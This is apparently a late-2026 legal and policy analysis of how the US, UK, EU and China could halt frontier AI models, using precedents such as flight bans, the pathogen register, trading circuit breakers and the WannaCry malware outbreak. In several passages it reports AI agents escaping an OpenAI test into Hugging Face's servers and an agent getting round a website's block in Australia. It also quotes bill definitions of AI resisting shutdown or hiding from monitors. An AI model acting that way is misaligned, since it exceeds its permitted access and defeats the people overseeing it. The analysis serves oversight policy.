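In February 2003, as war with Iraq approached, the FAA set up a wider zone around Washington in which pilots had to file flight plans and stay in radio contact, using a type of notice intended for short-term measures. Officials also restricted flights around New York and Chicago that year, but lifted those limits when the threat level fell. In Washington they proposed making the limits permanent and received more than 21,000 comments, nearly all opposed. The FAA shrank the zone and made it permanent anyway, as it explains in *Washington, DC Metropolitan Area Special Flight Rules Area* (2008). It told critics who thought the limits were temporary that nobody had known how long they would last. Congress had required the FAA to send a classified report every 60 days on why the zone was still needed. The agency admitted it had not sent these reports, and said the homeland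 security secretary had briefed Congress instead. The zone was still in force in April 2025, according to the FAA's *Restricted Airspace* (2025).

Officials let airlines resume flying quickly because the economy needed them. Private pilots were a much smaller interest group, and officials found it easy to keep restricting them. Access to Anthropic's models returned in a similar order in 2026, first to trusted partners and then to the public, though only a few days apart.

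### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Officials let research on anthrax continue and spent more on it, since the country now wanted better vaccines and treatments.

The investigation showed that the government did not know who had the bacterium. The FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held it, but only those that had sent or received samples since April 1997 had been required to register (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Congress closed this gap with two laws. The Patriot Act of October 2001 barred certain people, including fugitives and those with serious criminal convictions, from possessing listed agents. A 2002 law required every laboratory that holds a listed agent to register and to give access only to people who have passed a government security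 check. The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, now covers 63 agents and toxins. In 2024 it had 230 registered organisations and carried out 196 inspections. It can suspend a single laboratory's registration, so officials can stop work at one careless institution without stopping the rest of the field.

These rules would probably not have prevented the letters. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins died before any trial, and the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* is more cautious about the scientific evidence. But if the Justice Department was right, the attacker already had permission to handle anthrax, and a register would only have listed him. Officials later added rules aimed at insiders, including ongoing assessment of staff who work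 with the most dangerous agents.

Morse, who helped to design the original controls, found mixed evidence on how they affected research. Scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola after the new rules, but the number of anthrax papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3. The figure for a bacterium outside the rules also fell, from 26 to 17, so regulation explains only part of the drop. Researchers seem to have accepted the principle of regulation, since 93% of those in one survey agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

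A register of this kind would suit AI models that are unusually good at hacking or biology. The government's list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a crude version. An AI register would have the same weakness, because people could get some models without registering. Morse notes that anyone with some training in microbiology can isolate many of the listed agents from nature. Anyone with enough chips can likewise download and run an open-weight model.

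### Trading halts with a timer

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell 9% and then recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) reports that markets were already nervous about Europe's debts when one firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which track the value of leading shares, for over $4 billion. Other traders' computers spread the shock to other markets. *What Caused the Flash Crash* (Drum, 2010), drawing on the official investigation, reports that the fall ended after the futures exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

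After the flash crash of May 2010, regulators let automated trading continue but added more pauses. Five weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010), the US stock market regulator, approved a five-minute trading halt for any large company's shares that moved 10% in five minutes. Exchanges now set a permitted range around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the range and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

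A separate mechanism, the market-wide circuit breaker, stops trading in all shares when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. If the index had closed at 6,000, trading would stop for 15 minutes when it fell to 5,580, and for another 15 if it later reached 5,220. At 4,800 the market would close for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. No official has to declare an emergency or agree that it is over.

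Regulators needed several attempts to choose the triggers for circuit breakers. They introduced the breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and defined the triggers in points. By October 1997 share prices had risen so much that a fall of only 4.5% set off a half-hour pause, after which prices resumed falling. Regulators then raised the lowest trigger to 10%, which was too high to catch the 9% fall of 2010. They chose the present figures in 2012.

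The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On March 16 it did so one second after the market opened, and the S&P 500 still finished the day 12% down. The exchanges' own study, the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC called the evidence on this "not conclusive" in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), but it made the system permanent because the halts had worked as designed and did not appear to have done harm. That standard is reasonable for a 15-minute pause, but a government would need much better evidence to justify stopping AI companies for months.

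Circuit breakers work because everyone accepts the same number, and computers update it constantly. Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous the world's AI systems are at a given moment. But a narrower trigger is practical within a company, where a developer could automatically suspend any test in which an agent reaches a computer outside an approved list. With such a rule, the decision to halt would not have been left to OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026.

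A preset end time is harder to apply to AI. A fifteen-minute trading halt can give frightened traders enough time to reconsider, but the 737 MAX would have been just as dangerous after two weeks on the ground if Boeing had changed nothing. A timer would suit an AI halt meant to give investigators time to find out what was happening. If they found a real fault, officials would need a second order that stayed in force until a stated condition was met.

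### WannaCry, NotPetya and CrowdStrike

In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to release them. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. English hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated worldwide losses at up to $4 billion. Another malicious program, NotPetya, followed in June, spreading from Ukraine through updates to a popular accounting program. It severely disrupted the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

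The third disaster was an accident. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

Each of these cost far more than the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, and NotPetya cost about a hundred times that amount. Yet no government suspended Windows or CrowdStrike's software, or closed the data centres that depended on them. Ukraine came closest, but it acted against only one product from one supplier. In July 2017 its police seized the accounting software company's servers because they feared another attack, and advised customers to stop using the program.

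Governments did not order Windows switched off after WannaCry, or CrowdStrike's software after its faulty update, mainly because users depended on them. Ordering hospitals to switch off Windows would have extended WannaCry's disruption from some hospitals to all of them. The most useful thing a government could do was tell people to install the fix Microsoft had published two months before WannaCry appeared. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, before any official could have drafted an order. Suspending the company's software after that would have left its customers less protected against hackers. The FAA did hold some flights on the ground that morning, but at the request of airlines whose computers had failed.

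Governments also had attackers to blame in 2017. The United States and Britain attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military, and American prosecutors later charged individual hackers. Both programs used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency was widely reported to have developed and lost, so investigating the faults of Windows would have been awkward for the US government. CrowdStrike had no attacker to blame, but its punishment came mostly from customers and their lawyers. Congress questioned one of its executives but did not restrict its products.

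The United States has banned software when it distrusted the maker. In 2017 it ordered federal agencies to remove antivirus programs made by the Russian company Kaspersky, and in 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited their sale to Americans. Officials feared that Moscow could use the software for spying or sabotage, although Kaspersky had caused no disaster like NotPetya. Customers could easily buy a substitute. A foreign AI model with American competitors would be in much the same position.

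### Whether frontier AI is more like aircraft or software

A closed frontier model is as easy to stop as a fleet of airliners, but the longer people use it, the more they depend on it, as they do on Windows. Hardly any businesses relied on Fable 5 when the Commerce Department acted. A model that hospitals and banks had spent a year building into their systems would be much harder to withdraw.

Even then, officials could probably stop a single model while its competitors stayed online. Stopping every frontier model would leave customers without an alternative and disable tools that companies use to find and repair security flaws, which would be especially damaging during a cyberattack. Software is therefore the better comparison for the industry as a whole, and the most likely response to an incident is to repair the systems and pursue the culprits while the computers keep running.

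A fast-moving attack by an unknown culprit could be an exception. If AI agents were breaking into power companies and nobody could tell whose model they were using, officials might order every large developer to stop for a day or two, for the same reason the FAA grounded flights. To end the halt quickly, they would need a condition as simple as the new airport checks, such as requiring each developer to search its records for the attack and verify the identity of customers who run powerful agents. The halt would not stop attackers who were running an open-weight model on their own machines.

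The identity checks would probably stay after the models were available again. Large companies could absorb the cost, as the airlines did. Like Maryland's private pilots, independent researchers and small foreign firms would have little influence over when the rules were relaxed.

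## What could US officials order, and what would new bills add?

No federal law gives officials a general power to halt frontier AI. They could use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as controlling trade, supplying armies and managing telephone lines in wartime. Export control has been the most effective so far. It took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, mainly because the company could not tell its American users from its foreign ones. Two House bills would create a power specifically to stop an individual company's models, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want Congress to pause advanced development across the country. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

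### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Officials need only a national security or foreign policy reason to act, not an accident. They can impose the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of getting its letter, according to Rozenshtein. The government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model until then.

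In court, the government would struggle most to show that a person abroad who uses a model on an American server is receiving an export. Rozenshtein thinks the law applies most clearly to a model's weights. But the weights never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them would mainly stop the company's own foreign staff from working, including people it might need to repair the safeguards. Officials could also argue that some of a model's answers are exports, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and such information might include working attack code. That argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off every foreign user only if the company's filters were too weak to block those answers.

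The broadest argument is that any use from abroad is an export. Commerce has not traditionally treated online software that way, and in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use. A judge might ask why the House passed the bill if Commerce already had the power. The government could answer that a bill passed by one chamber in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and judges often accept that kind of answer.

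A company would also struggle to bring the case. Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law businesses normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. Anthropic would have had to show that Commerce had gone beyond its powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

Export controls are also limited in practice because they don't cover Americans. A developer that checked every user's nationality could obey a letter like the one in June and still serve citizens and permanent residents, while its American engineers trained the next model. If companies build such checks, Commerce will no longer be able to use export controls to shut models down within the United States.

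### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can do both in a day, and judges rarely question whether an emergency exists.

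The act would suit an order against a Chinese model, or an order cutting off foreign hackers who were using an American model. The Commerce Department relied on it for its 2024 ban on Kaspersky software. It would be a poor fit for the Hugging Face breach, in which an American company's agents broke out of an American company's test. Officials could probably find a foreign interest in the property, because large AI companies have foreign investors, but they would still have to identify a foreign threat.

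In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not let the president impose tariffs. A shutdown order would have a stronger basis in the act's text, which never mentions tariffs but expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" transactions. However, three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the principle that Congress must speak clearly before a president claims a power of vast economic importance, and they would probably apply it to an order closing the country's leading AI companies.

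The act also bars the president from restricting the exchange of "informational materials" with other countries. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. An AI company would surely argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials.

### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to fill government orders first and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. Presidents have mostly used the act to get goods made, such as ventilators in 2020. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its models.

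Officials could stop a training run by using the Defense Production Act to order cloud providers to give defence work priority on the same chips. Agencies already have procedures for such orders and could issue one within days. An order to leave the chips idle would be harder to justify, because a judge would ask what defence need it served. The act also restricts government control over the civilian market for a material unless the material is scarce and essential to defence.

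The act may be more useful for finding out what companies are doing. President Biden's 2023 order used another part of it to make developers report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Weeks after Pearl Harbor, Congress extended the president's wartime power over radio to cover wire communication. Section 706 of the Communications Act now lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" once he has proclaimed a war or a threat of war. He can also close radio stations in a national emergency, even without a threat of war.

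A proclamation can be issued as quickly as an emergency declaration, but the section's wording does not clearly cover a data centre. Data centres mainly compute rather than transmit, although the legal definition of wire communication also covers facilities and services "incidental" to transmission. The president would have a stronger legal case for closing the fibre links into the building, which would cut outsiders off from the models inside and from every other tenant's services. No president has used the section against the internet, and it is unsuitable for an accident because it requires a threat of war. Its use would be most plausible during a cyberattack by a foreign state.

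### Asking a judge

Officials could also ask a federal court for an injunction. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the company first. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, with one extension of the same length. A preliminary injunction can then last until the trial ends.

The government would need to show that the company had probably broken a law or was about to. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentional access to a computer without permission and lets victims seek an injunction. But nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, so a judge would have to decide whether a company acts intentionally when its software acts unprompted. Hugging Face also did not want to sue. The Federal Trade Commission can seek an injunction against deceptive business practices, which would help if a company had lied about a model's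 safety. There is also a precedent for acting without a specific statute. In 1895 the Supreme Court upheld an injunction the government had obtained against a railway strike because the strike obstructed mail and interstate trade.

An injunction has to fit the wrong that justifies it, so a judge could fairly easily stop one company's hacking tests but would have little reason to stop a competitor that had done nothing wrong.

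### Could the president act without a statute?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion set out what became the standard test, under which a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes.

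In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants and decided against it, which counted heavily against Truman. Congress has not rejected a power to shut down AI, so a president who ordered a general halt today would be in Jackson's uncertain middle category. He would probably still lose in court, because he would be commanding private companies at home without a law authorizing it. His position would be worse if Congress voted down one of the pending bills.

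Even if an order is unlawful, courts can take weeks to block it. Truman held the steel mills for three weeks before a judge first ruled against him, and the Supreme Court ruled against him five weeks later. An AI company might obey an unlawful order for that long, or settle, as Anthropic did.

### What Executive Order 14409 adds

The executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, gives officials no power to order a shutdown. An executive order can only direct how officials use powers they already have. This one expressly avoids creating a licensing or preclearance requirement for AI models, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

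Its main addition is a way to decide which models deserve attention. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking skill and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers of covered models can then join the voluntary scheme for showing them to the government before release. An earlier draft would have given officials 90 days with each model instead of 30, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

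The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These prosecutions and the classified test could supply evidence for using other powers. A poor test result might become the basis for the next export letter, and the developer might know little about the threshold.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to give the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, a shutdown power. Their AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, covers an AI system only if it meets three conditions. The computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

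It is unclear whether revenue from a new model's predecessors would count as its own. On a strict reading, Fable 5 would have been exempt in June because it had earned nothing in 2025. A company that only publishes weights for download might also be exempt. The secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so officials could close both gaps.

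Covered companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut a system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage, caused by conduct that "a developer or operator" did not intend, would qualify. So would three kinds of behaviour that need not harm anyone:

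- interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down
- hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

These definitions are so broad that a coding agent hiding a shortcut from its monitor could technically trigger the power. But an order has to be proportionate, so a court would probably reject one that shut down the whole model over this. It is less clear how the definitions apply to deliberate misuse. If an extortion gang used an agent to kill people, a court would have to decide whether to consider the intent of the gang or of the developer, who did not intend the deaths.

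The bill would let the secretary act only after an incident, so it would not have authorised the June order, which rested on a fear of future attacks. An order could apply only to the company involved in the incident, so the secretary could not use one to halt the industry. The measures listed in the bill all concern running a model, not training one.

In the hypothetical hospital case, the fourteen deaths would pass the threshold. Homeland Security could order the developer to cut off the contractor's account and leave everyone else online. But if the contractor had licensed the weights and was running the agent itself, the department could order it to stop only if the contractor had also earned $500 million from the technology.

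The bill sets no end date for an order and no condition for lifting one. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the model would stay off in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days of the order. The court would have no deadline, so a company might win only after its model was out of date, unless the judges suspended the order while they considered the case.

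A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. Fines that large would ruin a small developer, but a company that takes in $100 million a day ($36.5 billion a year) could afford to pay them for a while. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would defy a judge.

### Would the bill cover the Hugging Face breach?

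Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, but the bill might not have covered the breach. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during a test. It also notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI had not released the main model involved.

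OpenAI could argue that the test was still running when its agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But OpenAI could instead rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The government might also have more success acting against GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the agents used and which was on sale.

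The exemption has a sensible purpose, because developers would run fewer safety tests if every alarming result exposed them to a shutdown order. Congress could keep that protection and still cover a breach by ending the exemption as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test.

In the Medicare breach in Australia, the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, and only its method was unauthorised. Homeland Security would have to argue that getting around a website's block amounted to loss of control. If the agent had not hidden what it did, the department would have no other obvious argument, since the breach killed nobody and caused no large loss.

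### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would give the power to the commerce secretary instead. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day as Lieu's bill. Most of the act deals with safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews, but one section allows emergency orders against a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. These orders would therefore cover training and unreleased research models, with no exemption for testing.

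The secretary could act before any harm occurred, but only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The Hugging Face breach caused no harm on that scale, but officials could have argued that it might have, because agents were loose on a site used by thousands of developers.

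The bill applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, including those in the later stages of training. Officials could raise this figure but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the bill.

Orders would come in two stages. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could come before officials had finished their technical assessment. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, so the secretary could keep a model offline for at most 135 days before he had to renew the order. He could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need new findings based on the facts at that time. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the company met them.

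A company could demand a hearing within ten days of a provisional order. The government would have to hand over all the information it had relied on and prove that the order was justified, but a hearing officer chosen by the secretary could preside. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. An order as short as the 18-day one in June could therefore end without any judge reviewing whether the evidence supported it.

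Emergency orders would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer break them, which would probably include a cloud provider. They would normally cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its output. Fines could reach $10 million a day for each violation, and people who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In Jackson's terms, a president who used another route would be acting against Congress's wishes. An official could still evade the clause by giving a different reason. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the June controls, he referred to "diversion risks", and a future secretary could probably send another export letter on that basis.

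### The Sanders and Casar bill

The two House bills would let an official decide whether to stop a company. Sanders and Casar would instead have Congress decide in advance for every developer, pausing advanced development without requiring an incident first. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the permanent ban on superintelligence and supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

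An act of Congress would avoid the problem in *Youngstown* and leave companies with mainly constitutional objections. The strongest objection would probably be that the law is too vague, since a criminal law must tell people clearly what it forbids. Today's best models arguably already match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would make them superintelligent under the sponsors' summary. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to enter secured systems without permission, which OpenAI's agents did in July. If the final text kept such definitions, the law could force companies to withdraw current models, even though its sponsors present it as a ban on future ones.

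### Where the bills stand

Both House bills were still in committee in late November. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before this Congress ends on January 3, when every unfinished bill expires. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

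WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed the Sanders and Casar bill in mid-September as not yet formally introduced, while Crowell & Moring report that its sponsors introduced it in both houses that month. Neither house has passed it.

All three proposals will have better prospects in January, when Democrats take control of both houses and Lieu joins the House leadership. The new majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, still cannot override a veto alone. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A narrow emergency power with Republican sponsors might attract that many, or Trump might sign it. A national pause would almost certainly get neither the votes nor his signature unless an incident changed a great many minds.

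### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of them appears to let an official order a shutdown. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require similar plans, as well as incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. The states can fine developers that break these rules.

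In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state could suspend Cruise because the company needed a permit to put driverless cars on the road, but no state issues permits for frontier models.

A state attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction under consumer protection or public nuisance law. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so an order from a California judge could affect users everywhere.

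As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers' safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, but states could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the three states' laws as the target of this restriction. Her newer outline would let states keep stricter rules. Both versions would concentrate the emergency power in the federal government.

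### Abuse, vagueness and favouritism

A president could use a shutdown power to punish a company he disliked. The June order strengthened this fear because it applied to a company already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The decision also seems to have depended heavily on personal connections. According to Slaughter and May, the treasury secretary reportedly handled Amazon's warning although he did not oversee AI testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called that month for a government power to block dangerous models, but with safeguards against political favouritism.

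The FRONTIER Act would make favouritism harder to hide. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with some redactions, and send every emergency order to Congress within three days. He would still make the final decision, and his main technical adviser would be an official he had appointed. Lieu's bill requires the homeland security secretary to consult other officials and report each order to Congress, but not to publish it. Congress could improve both bills by requiring an outside body to confirm the evidence within a few days of an order. Licensed reviewers could do this quickly because the FRONTIER Act would already give them access to the largest developers.

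Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who may use a kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. Lieu's definition of loss of control deserves this criticism, though nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might fail. A vague trigger is much less dangerous when the order expires soon, but orders under Lieu's bill never expire. A 45-day limit like the one in the FRONTIER Act would remove much of the danger.

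Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, wants officials to give a company written notice and time to repair its safeguards before they restrict a model. She would also require officials to show that open-weight or foreign models do not already have the same ability. If they do, she argues, a shutdown adds no security and pushes customers towards models that no American official can switch off.

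These rules suit a case like Fable 5, where Anthropic repaired the fault within weeks and nobody had been hurt. But if agents were already attacking hospitals, each day of notice would allow another day of attacks. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary skip the notice when the danger is too close, provided he explains why in writing. An official in a hurry may use that exception too readily, but the company would at least have his reasons when it asked for a hearing.

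Current law also leaves companies open to abuse. In June, officials lacked a suitable power, so they stretched an old one, and Anthropic had no right to a hearing, a deadline or a stated way to get its models back.

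## What could Britain, the European Union and China order?

Of the three, only the European Union has a law written to take a frontier model off the market. China's government could probably stop a model faster, using general powers over companies and networks. British ministers have refused a special shutdown power for AI, but they could improvise one for 30 days under emergency law. None of them could directly switch off a model running in an American data centre.

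### The British off switch

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the security rules for essential services, such as energy and health, to data centres. In spring 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding an emergency power to it. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would let ministers write regulations allowing them to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer system and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. The power would apply whether the AI had acted by itself or on somebody's instructions, so it would clearly cover deliberate misuse, unlike the one in Ted Lieu's American bill.

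Ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government and regularly rehearse a shutdown. A closed data centre could reopen only after it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

The clause lets the High Court cancel measures and award compensation only when ministers have acted against somebody they suspect of breaking the rules. A company challenging the original order would have to use ordinary judicial review. The conditions for restarting cover data centres but not AI systems, and the clause sets no time limit for either.

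Eleven MPs from several parties supported the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. So did ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter regulation. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued that the power would also help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, but the amendment's wording doesn't support this. Ministers could act only after a computer system had been compromised, and only against AI already available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so a secret training run would meet neither condition.

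MPs debated the bill on June 16, four days after the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited that order as a reason to worry about relying on foreign technology, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Sobel's clause did not become part of the bill. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September, after the summer's breaches. He said ministers had no clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown.

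The government rejected the idea on September 11. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026)). This is true, but it is a poor objection to an emergency power over British data centres. If an attack on hospitals were coming from a data centre in Slough, closing it would help regardless of what happened abroad.

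The objection is stronger against halting development. Sobel also planned a separate AI Security Bill that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The bill would probably mainly affect London-based Google DeepMind, whose American parent could move the work abroad.

### What ministers chose instead

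On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government would set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He also promised to look at strengthening the bill. A week later ministers tabled a new clause, and detailed regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

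Critics disagree about how far the clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer could come under the rules as a critical supplier if a British energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause is too weak, describing it as a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

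The regulations will settle some of this, but both critics describe a power to investigate AI companies rather than to switch off their models. The House of Lords added AI agents to the bill, which was close to becoming law when MPs debated it again in late November. The government has not committed to a separate AI bill or to putting the AI Security Institute on a legal footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

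Another part of the bill might still support a shutdown. According to a briefing on Mondaq, it would let ministers order regulated companies to act against a national security risk, and these orders would override other legal requirements. A minister could try to use this power to make a data centre turn off an AI system, but a judge might hesitate to uphold the order because the government had just rejected an explicit power to do this.

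The bill's ordinary duties would apply only to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site purely for its own use. The few dozen chips that can run one copy of a frontier model draw less than a tenth of a megawatt. A small site could therefore host a dangerous agent without ever having to register with Ofcom, the regulator.

### Thirty days of emergency rules

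The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers a much broader power. They can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to health services, energy supplies or communications, so an AI agent locking staff out of sixty hospitals would qualify. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including allowing the seizure of property and banning specified activities.

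The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. Ministers must also believe that existing law might be too slow or too weak. If, as Clement-Jones complains, no other law clearly allows a shutdown, they would have a better case for using this one.

Both Houses must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, or they lapse. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days. Ministers can make new ones if the emergency continues, but must justify them to Parliament again. The act is therefore well suited to stopping an attack but not to keeping an industry closed while engineers spend a year on repairs. The penalties are also light, since the regulations cannot create an offence that carries more than three months in prison.

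Ministers might be reluctant to use the act. During the Covid pandemic they relied on public health law and a new act of Parliament instead. But that emergency unfolded over weeks. If AI agents were shutting down more hospitals every hour, Parliament might not have time to pass a new law.

### The European Union's recall power

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. These include the models behind all the leading chatbots. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that takes in $100 million a day, 3% of annual turnover would be about $1.1 billion, equal to about 55 days of the largest daily fine in Lieu's bill.

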